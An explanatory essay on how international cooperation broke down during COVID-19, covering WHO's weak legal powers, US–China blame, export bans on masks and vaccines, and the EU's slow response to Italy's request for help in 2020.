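# The breakdown of international cooperation during COVID-19 and the blame between the United States and China

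## The rules, institutions and rivalries in place in January 2020

COVID-19 is the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, a large city in central China, noticed the first known cases in December 2019, and by the end of March 2020 nearly every country had confirmed infections. During 2020 governments banned exports of protective equipment for health workers (masks, respirators, gloves, gowns and face shields), closed borders without consulting one another and argued over who was to blame. The most bitter dispute was between the United States and China, and during it the United States began to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. States had agreed on rules for such emergencies in 2005, but those rules left almost every important decision to national governments. In January 2020 the two most powerful governments, those of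 the United States and China, had only just called a truce in a trade war.

### WHO and the International Health Regulations

WHO's *Constitution* makes the agency "the directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work". Its member states meet once a year as the World Health Assembly, where they set its policy and choose its head, the Director-General. The staff collect reports of outbreaks, publish guidance and send experts or supplies to governments that ask for them, but they have no right to enter a country uninvited and cannot order a government to do anything.

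The duties of states come from a separate set of treaty rules, the International Health Regulations. The Assembly adopted the current version in 2005, after the epidemic of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, pushed states to quickly finish negotiations that had moved slowly for a decade. By 2020 the Regulations bound 196 states.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) require officials to assess an unusual outbreak against four criteria: serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the outbreak meets at least two, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and continue to share case numbers, laboratory results and any other information it obtains. The duty covers unexpected events "irrespective of origin or source",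 so it applies to a laboratory accident as well as to an infection from an animal.

WHO may also act on reports from the press or another government, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify them. That government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's help in assessing the risk, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is large enough. Otherwise, WHO generally does not circulate a government's notification more widely until the Director-General has declared an emergency, WHO has confirmed spread across borders, or one of a few other conditions is met.

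Declaring a "public health emergency of international concern" is WHO's highest level of alert. The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The Director-General alone decides whether to declare one, after consulting the affected state and an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The declaration comes with recommendations to governments, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice" and which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. WHO had reasons to declare emergencies sparingly. According to Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020), critics said the agency overreacted when it declared one over H1N1 influenza in 2009, and that criticism may have contributed to its late declaration over Ebola in 2014.

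The Regulations are meant to limit governments' travel restrictions. A government may go further than WHO advises, for instance by refusing entry to travellers, if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would protect people equally well. If the measure delays people or goods for more than a day, the government must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can then ask the government to reconsider, but the procedure provides no further step.

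The Regulations also set no penalty for a government that ignores any of these duties. Two states in dispute over the Regulations should negotiate. They can take the matter to the Director-General if both agree, and arbitration is compulsory only if both have accepted it in advance. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, called this system "very weak" in Health Policy Watch's *WHO's Legal Mandate Is Weak In Responding To COVID-19 Emergency*. In the same article, Steven Solomon, a WHO lawyer, suggested that member states could create an enforcement mechanism if they were interested in one. They had not been interested, and any government that might want to hold a neighbour to the rules might one day break them itself.

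States have little incentive to report outbreaks early. South Korea lost $2.6 billion in tourism revenue after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, that infected 185 people, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of a review requested by the World Health Assembly. A government that reports an outbreak can expect such losses within days, while one that delays mainly risks its reputation.

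The Assembly amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) calls this the most significant reform since the Regulations were adopted. The new text names equity and solidarity as principles but still has no penalties. It also adds the term "pandemic emergency", which *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (Resolve to Save Lives, 2026) lists among the definitions that states must now adopt unless they opt out.

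### Trade, summits and the Security Council

Other bodies also had some claim to act in a global emergency. The World Trade Organization administers the main treaties on international trade and rules on disputes over them, but the United States had blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which since December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The G20 is a larger group that also includes China, India and other large economies. Neither group has a founding treaty or a permanent staff, so each does only what its leaders agree to do.

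The UN Security Council is the only body with the power to compel governments, because its fifteen members can pass resolutions that bind every state. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution, so the Council cannot use this power when Washington and Beijing disagree.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists call pandemic control a public good because no state can be excluded from its benefits. Each state is therefore tempted to free ride, which means letting others pay. Suppose ten states can each spend 10 on controlling a disease, and every 10 spent brings each of the ten, including the spender, a benefit of 3. The group gains 30 for every 10 spent, but the spender gets back only 3 and so loses 7. Each government does best if the others spend and it does not, and if all of them reason this way, nobody spends anything.

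How much damage free riding does depends on how the separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the main cases in 1983.

Sometimes countries' efforts add up, as they do in reducing the amount of virus in circulation. Every infection that a country prevents lowers its neighbours' exposure and gives the virus one fewer chance to mutate. The arithmetic above applies in full to this case.

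For other goods, only the best effort counts. Once one laboratory has found a vaccine design that works, weaker laboratories add little, and a large state may gain so much from success that it will pay for the search alone. The knowledge of how to make the vaccine is a public good if its owner shares it, but doses and masks are not, because two people cannot use the same one. Much of what governments fought over in 2020 was scarce goods like these.

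Other public goods are provided only as well as the weakest contributor manages. The standard example is catching a new virus before it spreads, because excellent surveillance in a hundred countries will not contain an outbreak that another country misses or hides. A government has less reason to free ride here, since its own lapse harms it too. But it also has little reason to do better than it expects the worst performer to do, and a strong state is often wise to spend money on helping a weak one.

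That assumes someone can tell which states are weak. Before the pandemic, governments' own assessments of their readiness averaged 64 out of 100. The Independent Panel found that neither these scores nor two other rankings predicted how well countries coped. One of those rankings, the Global Health Security Index, had put the United States first. The rankings had left out political leadership, public trust and speed.

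### The United States and China

The tariff war began in 2018, when President Donald Trump's administration put duties on Chinese goods, citing the theft of American technology, and China responded with its own duties. By the end of 2019 the tariffs covered most of what the two countries sold each other. On 15 January 2020 Trump and the Chinese vice-premier Liu He signed the "Phase One" agreement in Washington. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, above 2017 levels. The United States halved one set of tariffs and kept most of the rest, and the two sides put off their dispute over Chinese industrial subsidies. On the same day, the Chinese authorities agreed with WHO's Beijing office on a first visit to Wuhan.

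American health officials had meanwhile been leaving Beijing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had worked in China for 30 years. Agency figures in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) show that its office there had 47 employees in March 2019, eight of them American, and 14 in December, three of them American. The programme for detecting new infectious diseases went from four Americans to none. *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (KFF Health News, 2020) reports that Linda Quick, an epidemiologist who worked inside China's own disease control agency, left amid the trade dispute after learning that her job would end in September 2019.

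Both money and politics contributed to this. The disease-detection work relied on about $600 million that Congress had approved after the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and the money ran out in 2019. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* cites an American official who said the White House had pressed agencies to drop their programmes in China because it "saw the relationship as one-sided". The US aid agency closed its Beijing office in 2019, citing reduced access to Chinese officials and a clash of values. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, had closed all its overseas offices, including the one in Beijing, in 2018.

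It is hard to say what difference the missing staff would have made. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Reuters that the problem was China and its censorship. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told Greenberg that more Americans in the office might have brought earlier information. McNabb's point is more convincing for the turn of the year, when local officials accused a Wuhan doctor of spreading rumours after he shared a warning on 30 December. Over the following three weeks, a trusted colleague inside the Chinese agency could have helped more, because the Regulations send nearly every official warning through the affected government.

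### From the first reports to the word "pandemic"

The Independent Panel pieced together the sequence below from WHO's internal papers, submissions by governments, published studies and interviews.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases; WHO learns of the outbreak |
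| 3 January 2020 | China's National Health Commission briefs WHO on 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The first complete genome of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee splits over whether to recommend an emergency; Wuhan locks down |
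| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

The Independent Panel found that the news reached WHO by three routes on 31 December. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO after seeing press reports, a disease-monitoring website carried a translated article, and WHO's office in China spotted the Wuhan bulletin. Many accounts say China informed WHO that day, but none of the three routes was a notification from Beijing. WHO asked for more information on 1 January and got its first briefing on 3 January.

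It is hard to say whether China broke the Regulations in those days. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises China's official chronology, in which a hospital reported cases to a district office on 27 December. But the 24-hour limit starts when the government has assessed an event, not when the first patient falls ill, so a slow assessment also delays the deadline.

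The most damaging delay was in confirming that the virus spread between people. In late December, doctors in Wuhan saw a woman who had been to the Huanan seafood market, the suspected source, and her husband and son, who had not been there but had similar lung damage. Yet around 11 January the city's health commission reported no evidence that the virus passed from person to person, and Wang Guangfa, an expert sent from Beijing, called the spread "controlled", according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. WHO received a fuller list of cases only on 16 January. Public confirmation came on 20 January, along with the news that health workers were among the infected. People left Wuhan almost freely until the lockdown three days later, and many went abroad.

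In public statements during these weeks, WHO warned that the virus might pass between people but repeated that definitive evidence was lacking, according to *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a companion to the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. On 19 January, WHO's regional office first reported evidence of limited transmission between people. Two days later the office said it was "now very clear" that at least some was occurring, a statement quoted in Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021). WHO also publicly praised the Chinese authorities. It depended on them for case data and permission to visit, which partly explains its tone.

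The Independent Panel judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one, and that WHO could have told governments much earlier to assume that the virus was spreading between people. It partly blamed the Regulations, which it called "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. In an interim report of January 2021, it also judged that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in early 2020, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

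Earlier openness in Wuhan would have given governments more time, but most did little with the time they had. When the Emergency Committee recommended declaring an international emergency on 30 January, it said that countries could still interrupt the spread by finding cases early, isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Only a minority put comprehensive measures in place. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", and it attributes the inaction partly to ignorance of the threat and partly to a calculation that waiting would do less damage than acting. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March because the emergency declaration had failed to move governments. The word "pandemic" did not appear in the Regulations and created no new duties, but many governments acted only after WHO used it.

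## Export bans on protective equipment and vaccines

When governments acted in March 2020, many began by restricting exports of masks and gowns. They used quotas, licence requirements and bans, and some seized what local factories made. These measures could help hospitals in the countries that imposed them, but together they left importing countries competing for a smaller supply just as their own patients began to arrive.

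### How one ban leads to another

When hospitals everywhere want more masks, factories cannot make many more within a few weeks, so the price rises. If one exporting country then bans mask exports, its own hospitals find more masks at a lower price, while buyers elsewhere compete for what remains and the world price rises again. Factories in other exporting countries can now earn more by selling abroad, so masks will leave those countries unless their governments stop them. A government that would have left trade alone now has a reason to impose its own ban, which raises the price for everyone who has not yet acted. *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020), a note by the staff of the World Trade Organization, calls this a domino effect.

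A simple approximation gives the size of the price rise. Economists use elasticities to measure how strongly sellers and buyers respond to price. A supply elasticity of 0.2 means that sellers offer 2% more when the price goes up by 10%, and a demand elasticity of 0.3 means that buyers then purchase 3% less. After a ban, the price has to rise until the extra output and the forgone purchases together fill the gap:

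percentage price rise ≈ percentage of supply withdrawn ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country withdraws 20% of world supply and the two elasticities add up to 0.5. The price rises by 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40%. If a second exporter then withdraws another 10% of the original supply, the total withdrawn is 30% and the price rises to 60% above its starting level. Countries without factories pay the full increase, while the second exporter's hospitals avoid it.

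The formula is accurate only for small changes, but it shows why bans do so much damage in an emergency. A nurse cannot manage with far fewer masks, and a new production line takes time to build, so the elasticities of demand and supply are both low. If they summed to 0.25, the first ban alone would raise the price by 80%.

### China holds on to its masks

China was the first country to run short of protective equipment and also the world's largest supplier. It had provided more than 40% of the world's imports of five kinds of this equipment, according to Chad Bown's chapter in *COVID-19 and Trade Policy* (2020). But its factories made only about 20 million masks a day in January 2020. *Chinese whispers* (Evenett, 2020) cites an OECD estimate that China's medical, manufacturing and transport workers alone would need 240 million a day.

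In early 2020, China imported more protective equipment and exported less. *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (Bown, 2022) found that China exported 12.5% fewer masks and respirators in the first quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, and 22.1% fewer protective garments. *Export Restrictions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Casey and Cimino-Isaacs, 2020), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that some analysts blame the Chinese government for the global scarcity, arguing that it was set off by large state-backed purchases abroad and priority for domestic users.

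Beijing denied restricting exports, but 3M (2020), an American manufacturer with a respirator plant in Shanghai, said it had "secured approval from China" to send 10 million of its own respirators to the United States. Officials evidently had some say over what left the country. Part of the fall in exports can be explained without any policy, however. Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had made more than a third of China's exported protective garments and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the drop in those exports. Bown cautions that trade figures alone cannot separate the effects of a local outbreak, a closed factory and an export ban, because all three lower exports in the same way.

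The missing exports also explain little of the rise in prices. If a country with 40% of the market exports 12.5% less, traded supply falls by about 5%. With the invented elasticity of 0.5, that would raise the price by 10%. In April 2020 the price of Chinese masks and respirators was about 720% above its December level, although China was by then exporting nearly twice its usual volume. Even allowing for the crude formula and for the masks China had bought abroad, most of that increase must have come from demand. Export bans made the shortage worse and changed who went without, but the shortage would have been severe without them.

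The Chinese government reported on 6 March 2020 that daily output of ordinary masks had reached 100 million. China's exports of protective equipment rose from $22.9 billion in 2019 to $88.1 billion in 2020.

American officials suspected Beijing of choosing its customers for political reasons, and Casey and Cimino-Isaacs wrote in August that it appeared to be doing so. Bown's full-year data give that suspicion little support, because exports to the United States recovered much as exports elsewhere did. From April to December, China sold 184% more protective garments to the United States than a year earlier and 179% more to the European Union. Mask sales to the United States rose less than those to the EU (78% against 183%), but they had been more than twice as large a year earlier.

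### The American rule and the dispute with 3M

The United States entered the pandemic with fewer Chinese supplies than usual, partly because of its own tariffs. In September 2019 the Trump administration put a new 15% duty on several kinds of protective equipment. Bown found that imports from China fell over the next four months for four of the five products he examined. For masks, face shields and protective garments, American buyers did not make up the difference elsewhere. On 31 January 2020 a trade association asked the administration to lift the duties on medical supplies. The administration exempted masks and respirators on 17 March.

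By early April the US national stockpile was almost empty. On 2 April the White House invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, and required 3M to fill the government's respirator orders first. According to 3M, the administration also asked it to import more respirators from its factories abroad and to stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M publicly objected to stopping the exports, saying that health workers there depended on them and that the United States would end up with fewer respirators if other countries retaliated.

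3M had a commercial interest in continuing to export, but its argument was sound. In 2019 the United States imported more than five times as much of this equipment as it exported, so it stood to lose far more from a round of export bans than it could gain by joining one.

On 6 April, 3M and the Trump administration announced a deal under which 3M would keep exporting respirators and would import 166.5 million from its plants in China over three months. The next day the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) restricted exports anyway. FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020) covered N95 respirators, other disposable respirators, reusable respirators and their filters, surgical masks, and medical gloves. Customs officers were to hold each shipment while FEMA decided whether to buy it, return it to the domestic market or allow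 its export. Manufacturers with export contracts dating from before 2020 could keep shipping if they had sold at least 80% of their American output at home over the previous year, although FEMA could override this exemption.

The first version of FEMA's export rule did not exempt Canada and Mexico, which bought most of the exports it covered. FEMA exempted them on 17 April 2020. It extended the rule twice, and announced at the end of December that a modified version would run until 30 June 2021.

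The rule's effect on trade is unclear. Bown reports that American exports of respirators and masks to Canada and Mexico were 26% higher in the last three quarters of 2020 than a year earlier, but nobody knows how much higher they would have been without the rule. The damage to trust is clearer. In August 2020 the governments of Canada and Ontario agreed to subsidise a 3M respirator plant in Canada so that the country would depend less on the United States in a future emergency.

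### Counting the restrictions

Global Trade Alert, a monitoring team at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, made the first counts of these restrictions. Its head, Simon Evenett, found from press reports that 24 countries had limited exports of medical supplies by 10 March. They had introduced more than half of these measures in the previous ten days, according to his column for VoxEU, an economics site. India, one of the 24, had relaxed some of its limits on mask exports in early February, which let some masks go to China, but it then banned the export of 26 drug ingredients and of some medicines made from them, including paracetamol. Evenett (2020) called the practice *Sicken thy neighbour* in a paper of that title, adapting "beggar thy neighbour", the old phrase for trade policies that enrich one country by impoverishing another.

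*Tackling COVID-19 Together* (Evenett, 2020) reported that the total had risen to 54 governments by 21 March. On 23 April the WTO counted 80 countries and customs territories, but its count also included restrictions on food and other goods. WTO staff had compiled the list from governments' own reports, official websites, other international organisations and the news. Only 13 WTO members had formally notified the organisation of their measures.

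Comparing 80 with 13 makes governments look more secretive than they were. The 80 includes each European Union member state separately, while the EU is only one of the 13. Thirteen of 46 WTO members had given notice if the EU is counted once, or 39 of 72 if its member states are counted separately. Members also had up to six months to give notice. The real harm was that hospitals and distributors looking for a new supplier could not tell which countries were still willing to sell.

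A later database by Global Trade Alert, the World Bank and the European University Institute listed 202 export controls on medical goods and medicines by 91 jurisdictions as of 4 September. It used a wide definition that included requisitions and official pressure on firms not to sell abroad. Casey and Cimino-Isaacs, using Global Trade Alert figures up to mid-August, had counted 67 countries. Any total should therefore be cited with its date and definition.

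The speed of the increase fits the domino effect, but there is a simpler explanation. Controls spread westward with the virus, and a government facing its first full wards might have banned exports whatever its neighbours did. The food trade offers a partial test. In 2007 and 2008, export bans spread from one food producer to the next and pushed prices up. In 2020 only 33 jurisdictions restricted food exports, with no rush in March and April. One explanation, which Evenett takes from Bown, is that governments had set up a shared system for reporting food stocks and prices after the earlier crisis, so they could see that there was enough food. No such system existed for masks. This explanation is plausible, but masks, unlike food, were scarce in 2020, and better information would not have changed that.

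### Why trade law allowed it

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, bans export prohibitions and quotas but exempts restrictions "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other essential products. Masks easily fit that description in March 2020. A restriction that meets these conditions does not breach the article, so it needs no separate justification.

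Article XX offers a second exception, for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", but it is harder to use. The government has to prove that its restriction qualifies, and a panel of judges would weigh how much the restriction helps against how much trade it blocks. The country that has lost its supplies can argue that a milder measure would have worked as well. The restriction also must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position.

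Governments had little reason to fear WTO enforcement in 2020, because no panel could have ruled before the shortage ended and the WTO's appeals body was already out of action. Pelc (2020), in *Can COVID-Era Export Restrictions Be Deterred?*, describes export limits as a legal grey zone in which they nominally violate the rules but have enough exceptions to be permissible. Evenett adds that the WTO has much more extensive rules on restricting imports than on restricting exports.

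Governments could promise more than the law required. In May 2020, 42 WTO members pledged to lift their emergency measures as soon as possible. The United States, the European Union and China did not join the pledge.

### Were the bans justified?

A health minister who lets masks go abroad while local nurses work without them has failed in an obvious duty. The usual economic case for open trade is also weaker for masks than for most goods. One rough estimate that Bown cites put the social value of a single respirator for an American hospital worker at more than a million dollars, far above any price a hospital would pay. If price alone decides where masks go, the hospital that needs them most may be outbid. Supporters of the FEMA rule also pointed out that traders could evade the government's recent ban on domestic hoarding by selling abroad.

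The second argument is that a government that keeps its market open relies on others to do the same, and by mid-March few could trust that they would. Governments had already blocked supplies to buyers with valid contracts. In early March the German authorities stopped 240,000 masks on their way to a Swiss buyer, and a French requisition order kept a manufacturer from filling a large order for Britain's health service.

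Bans do seem to achieve their immediate aim. *(Unintended) Consequences of export restrictions on medical goods during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) simulated their effects and found that prices of protective garments fell by an average of 35.3% across ten countries that imposed them, with much larger falls in big exporters such as Vietnam and Thailand. Actual prices may show the same effect. The prices Canadian and Mexican buyers paid for American respirators and masks peaked at 120% above pre-pandemic levels, a fraction of the increase for Chinese ones. Bown asks whether the export controls held these prices down but does not claim to have shown it.

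A lower price also gives factories less reason to expand. Evenett objected in March 2020 that a ban secures the masks that already exist but loses those that firms would otherwise have made. This is true if firms need foreign sales to justify new machines, but Chinese mask output grew fivefold in a few weeks while most of the masks stayed in China. A state that promises to buy everything can make up for the lost exports. Evenett himself proposed guaranteed minimum prices for equipment sold to the state, which would work just as well without a ban.

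Poor importers had no such remedy. Many had no factories to expand and had relied on suppliers that were now restricting exports. Cape Verde had bought at least three-quarters of its imports of each of five kinds of equipment from the EU, which restricted sales outside the bloc from 15 March. Jamaica got more than half of its respirators, masks and gloves from the United States. The revised FEMA rule let charities send equipment for free distribution but had no general exemption for Jamaican hospitals that wanted to buy their own. These shares measure each country's exposure to the restrictions, but not how many health workers went unprotected or fell ill as a result.

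Evenett's team found no export curbs on medical goods in Canada, Japan, Mexico or New Zealand. And 105 jurisdictions made it easier to import medical supplies, which shows that these policies had little to do with ordinary protectionism. Governments wanted as many masks as possible inside their borders, wherever they came from. Many governments withdrew their strictest measures within months, according to *Value chain approaches to reducing policy spillovers on international business*, but several countries still had controls in place eight months into the pandemic.

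### The same problem with vaccines

In August 2020, before any large trial had shown that a vaccine worked, Casey and Cimino-Isaacs reported fears that governments would restrict exports of vaccines and their ingredients too. Early in 2021, after AstraZeneca told the European Union that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned, the EU began to require manufacturers to get permission before exporting vaccines. Italy used the new rule to stop a shipment to Australia.

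Export limits affected vaccines differently from protective equipment. Governments had mostly agreed vaccine prices with manufacturers in advance, so a country that lost its doses faced a longer wait rather than a soaring price. Meanwhile, people at much lower risk in other countries got vaccinated.

Countries that relied on COVAX waited longest for vaccines. COVAX was an international programme that bought vaccines in bulk and supplied them to poorer countries, largely at donors' expense. It had counted on the Serum Institute of India, a private company, as its main early supplier. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021 and hospitals ran out of oxygen, the government kept nearly all the country's doses for its own people. The Serum Institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late that year, and COVAX fell far short of its 2021 target.

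India restricted vaccine exports much as Germany and the United States had restricted mask exports a year earlier, but in a worse emergency. Its restrictions were only one cause of the shortfall, since rich countries had reserved much of the early production before COVAX had the money to compete. It is therefore difficult to say how many deaths the restrictions caused. Any estimate also has to assume where the missing doses would have gone, whether clinics could have given them in time, and how many of the people waiting had already been infected. It is clearer that depending on one manufacturer in one country left COVAX exposed to the kind of ban that dozens of governments had imposed the year before.

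## The European Union's failure to help Italy, and its repair

When Italy asked for protective equipment on 26 February 2020, no other member of the European Union (EU) offered any, and within a week France and Germany were blocking mask exports. The EU should have found it easier than most groups of countries to share masks, because its 27 member states have a common market and trade policy and help each other after floods and fires. Germany lifted its ban on 19 March. In July the member states agreed to borrow €750 billion together, with Italy as the largest recipient.

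### An unanswered request

Italy made its request through the EU Civil Protection Mechanism. A government that cannot cope with a disaster sends a list of its needs to a centre run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The centre forwards the list to the other participating states, and each decides whether to offer help. *International and European Emergency Assistance to EU Member States* explains that the EU treaties let the Commission support and coordinate this help but not order any state to give it.

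The EU's disaster aid system had coped well with disasters that struck one country at a time. When forests burned in Sweden in 2018, Italy sent two aircraft in the middle of its own fire season, according to The Business Standard's *EU is abandoning Italy in its hour of need*. In a pandemic, every possible donor expects to need the same goods. EU lawmakers created a reserve called rescEU in 2019 because voluntary offers might fall short if disasters hit several members at once, but in February 2020 the reserve had no masks.

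In an investigation printed by the Taipei Times (2020), Janez Lenarčič, the commissioner for crisis management, blamed "a lack of equipment" more than a lack of solidarity. His explanation has a good deal of truth in it. France's stockpile had fallen from 1.7 billion masks in 2011 to 117 million, and Belgium had ordered the destruction of 38 million in 2017 without replacing them. But France still had masks. Governments had too few to feel safe, and they did not want to part with any.

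On 27 January, health officials from the member states told the Commission that they were well prepared and needed no extra equipment. EU members sent China 56 tonnes of supplies in February, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Crisis at the commission* (2020) found, and the last flight left Vienna three days before Italy's request. Italy itself had sent 1.5 tonnes. The Commission kept asking for figures on stocks but, according to Lenarčič, never got the full data, so it learned how bad the shortage was only when nobody answered Italy.

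### National bans in a common market

Italy was among the first EU members to restrict exports. Around 25 February its civil protection chief, Angelo Borrelli, banned exports of medical supplies unless he personally approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scramble for supplies to fight coronavirus strains global solidarity* (2020). On 3 March President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would requisition all masks in the country. Germany banned exports of protective equipment the next day, including to the rest of the EU, as the law firm Reed Smith noted at the time. Fifteen members restricted the movement of equipment or medicines within the EU.

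These measures caught goods that belonged to other countries' hospitals, because companies in a common market often supply several countries from one warehouse. The Swedish firm Mölnlycke kept its stock for southern Europe, Belgium and the Netherlands in Lyon. *Coronavirus: European solidarity sidelined as French interests take priority* (Marlowe, 2020) reports that the French authorities seized about six million masks there, all already under contract, including a million each for Italy and Spain. The company ordered replacements from Asia, and the French took some of those too. Austria's economy minister complained to reporters in Vienna that Germany was also holding products for the Austrian market "just because they happen to be stored in a German location".

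Governments were also closing their borders to one another. Most EU members belong to the Schengen area, whose countries had abolished routine passport checks at their shared borders. Germany partly closed its borders with France, Austria and Switzerland on 16 March, and many other members brought back checks that month. Lenarčič complained that some governments had not even talked to their neighbours. Lorries queued for up to 50 kilometres at the German–Polish border, where Poland had introduced checks. Some were carrying supplies hospitals were waiting for.

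On 23 March the Commission asked governments to open "green lanes", border crossings on the main routes where any goods vehicle should get through within 15 minutes, including health checks. This guidance was not binding, and it did not make it easier for travellers to cross. Most governments lifted their checks on travellers from other member states in June.

### Moving the barrier to the outer border

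The Commission had some legal power over the bans on mask exports. EU law allows a member to restrict trade to protect health, but only as far as necessary. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission threatened Germany with infringement proceedings, which can end in a judgment by the EU's court. Such cases usually take years, so the threat alone would not have freed many masks that spring.

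Germany also had a practical reason for including its neighbours in the ban. If it had exempted EU members, traders in any member state without export controls, such as Austria, could have resold German masks anywhere in the world. If every member controls exports at the EU's outer border, a country can supply its neighbours without losing the goods to buyers outside the EU.

In an internal email of 28 February, released from the files of the German economics ministry (BMWi), officials in Berlin asked the ministry to start the procedure for an EU-wide export control and to prepare a national measure. Germany imposed its national ban five days later, blocking supplies to other EU members while it was still seeking a European solution. By 9 March officials were weighing exemptions for urgent deliveries to other members and for requests made through the Civil Protection Mechanism, which Italy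 had used to ask for help.

The solution was the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402* (2020), which came into force on 15 March and required a permit to send protective equipment out of the EU. National authorities issued the permits, and the rule expired after six weeks. The Commission could adopt it quickly because members have given the EU authority over external trade, but not over health. Also on 15 March, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said that Germany and France had agreed to let equipment go to Italy.

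Germany lifted its own ban four days later. *Federal Foreign Office on the lifting of the national authorisation requirement* (2020) says that the EU regulation "made possible" the decision. This explanation is convenient for a government retreating under legal threat and public anger, but the February email makes it believable.

France was slower to lift its restrictions. It told the Commission it would not block supplies to other members once it had met its own vital needs, and on 23 March it renewed its requisition until the end of May. Sweden had accepted limits on exports outside the EU in the belief that France would lift its limits on exports to other members. France released two million Mölnlycke masks for Italy and Spain only after the Swedish prime minister, Stefan Löfven, raised the matter with Macron. In early April Breton said that only Poland and Slovakia still had bans, although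 EU Reporter's *Commission begins the work of the new Single Market Enforcement Task Force* (2020) describes a meeting later that month on restrictions still holding up masks and food.

Countries just outside the EU now faced the same problem Italy had. The permit rule applied to Switzerland and Norway for about a week, and to Serbia and its neighbours until late April, as Bown recounts. The rule was lenient by the end. In its last month, when it covered fewer products, exporters made more than 1,300 applications and got 95% approved, though nobody counted the sales firms gave up without applying.

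### Buying and sharing equipment

EU members had been able to buy medical supplies jointly since 2013. In mid-January the Commission suggested doing so for protective equipment, but joint buying did not start until the end of February. By then stocks were running out worldwide, and on 12 March the Commission published a notice that the tender had failed to find a supplier. The first contract followed on 2 April, and the first masks arrived on 8 June, after Italy's first wave had ended.

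The scheme's contracts would have hurt it even if it had started earlier. They gave governments the option to buy on agreed terms but no obligation, so a manufacturer could not be sure of selling anything. Meanwhile, the same governments were bidding against the scheme by offering firm orders to Chinese factories on their own.

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's initial contribution to the public health response to COVID-19* (2021) reports that by 30 June 2020 members had ordered 5.5 million masks through joint procurement. One member had ordered 3.4 billion on its own, about 600 times as many. The auditors stress that their report is a review, not an audit, and that the joint contracts ran for at least a year. Most of the 18 national health authorities that answered their survey called the scheme somewhat useful, but it delivered too late for the emergency in March and April.

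rescEU was a little faster and even smaller. On 19 March the Commission extended the reserve to medical equipment and offered to pay the full cost, with member states buying and storing the goods. The first masks reached Italy on 25 April. By the end of June rescEU had delivered 370,000 masks to six countries. Some estimates put Europe's needs in April at 10 million a day, so that was less than an hour's supply.

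Most of the European help Italy received came directly from individual governments. Germany sent seven tonnes of equipment on 21 and 22 March, including ventilators, and by 1 April its hospitals had taken in 20 seriously ill Italian patients. Hospitals in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg also took patients from France. A team of Polish doctors and paramedics worked in Brescia. The EU's Civil Protection Mechanism sent doctors and nurses from Romania and Norway to Milan and Bergamo, but by then Chinese supplies had been in Italy for weeks.

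The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, apologised to Italians in a newspaper letter on 2 April. Two weeks later she told the European Parliament that too many had not been there on time when the country needed help, and that Europe as a whole owed Italy "a heartfelt apology".

### Common debt, refused in March and agreed in July

The larger dispute was over money. On 25 March nine governments, including Italy, France and Spain, called for the EU to issue common debt, which the press named "coronabonds". Italy already had one of the largest public debts in the world relative to its economy, and lenders charged it higher interest than they charged Germany. If all the member states stood behind a bond, Italy could borrow more cheaply. Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland refused because their taxpayers might have to pay for borrowing that other governments had decided on.

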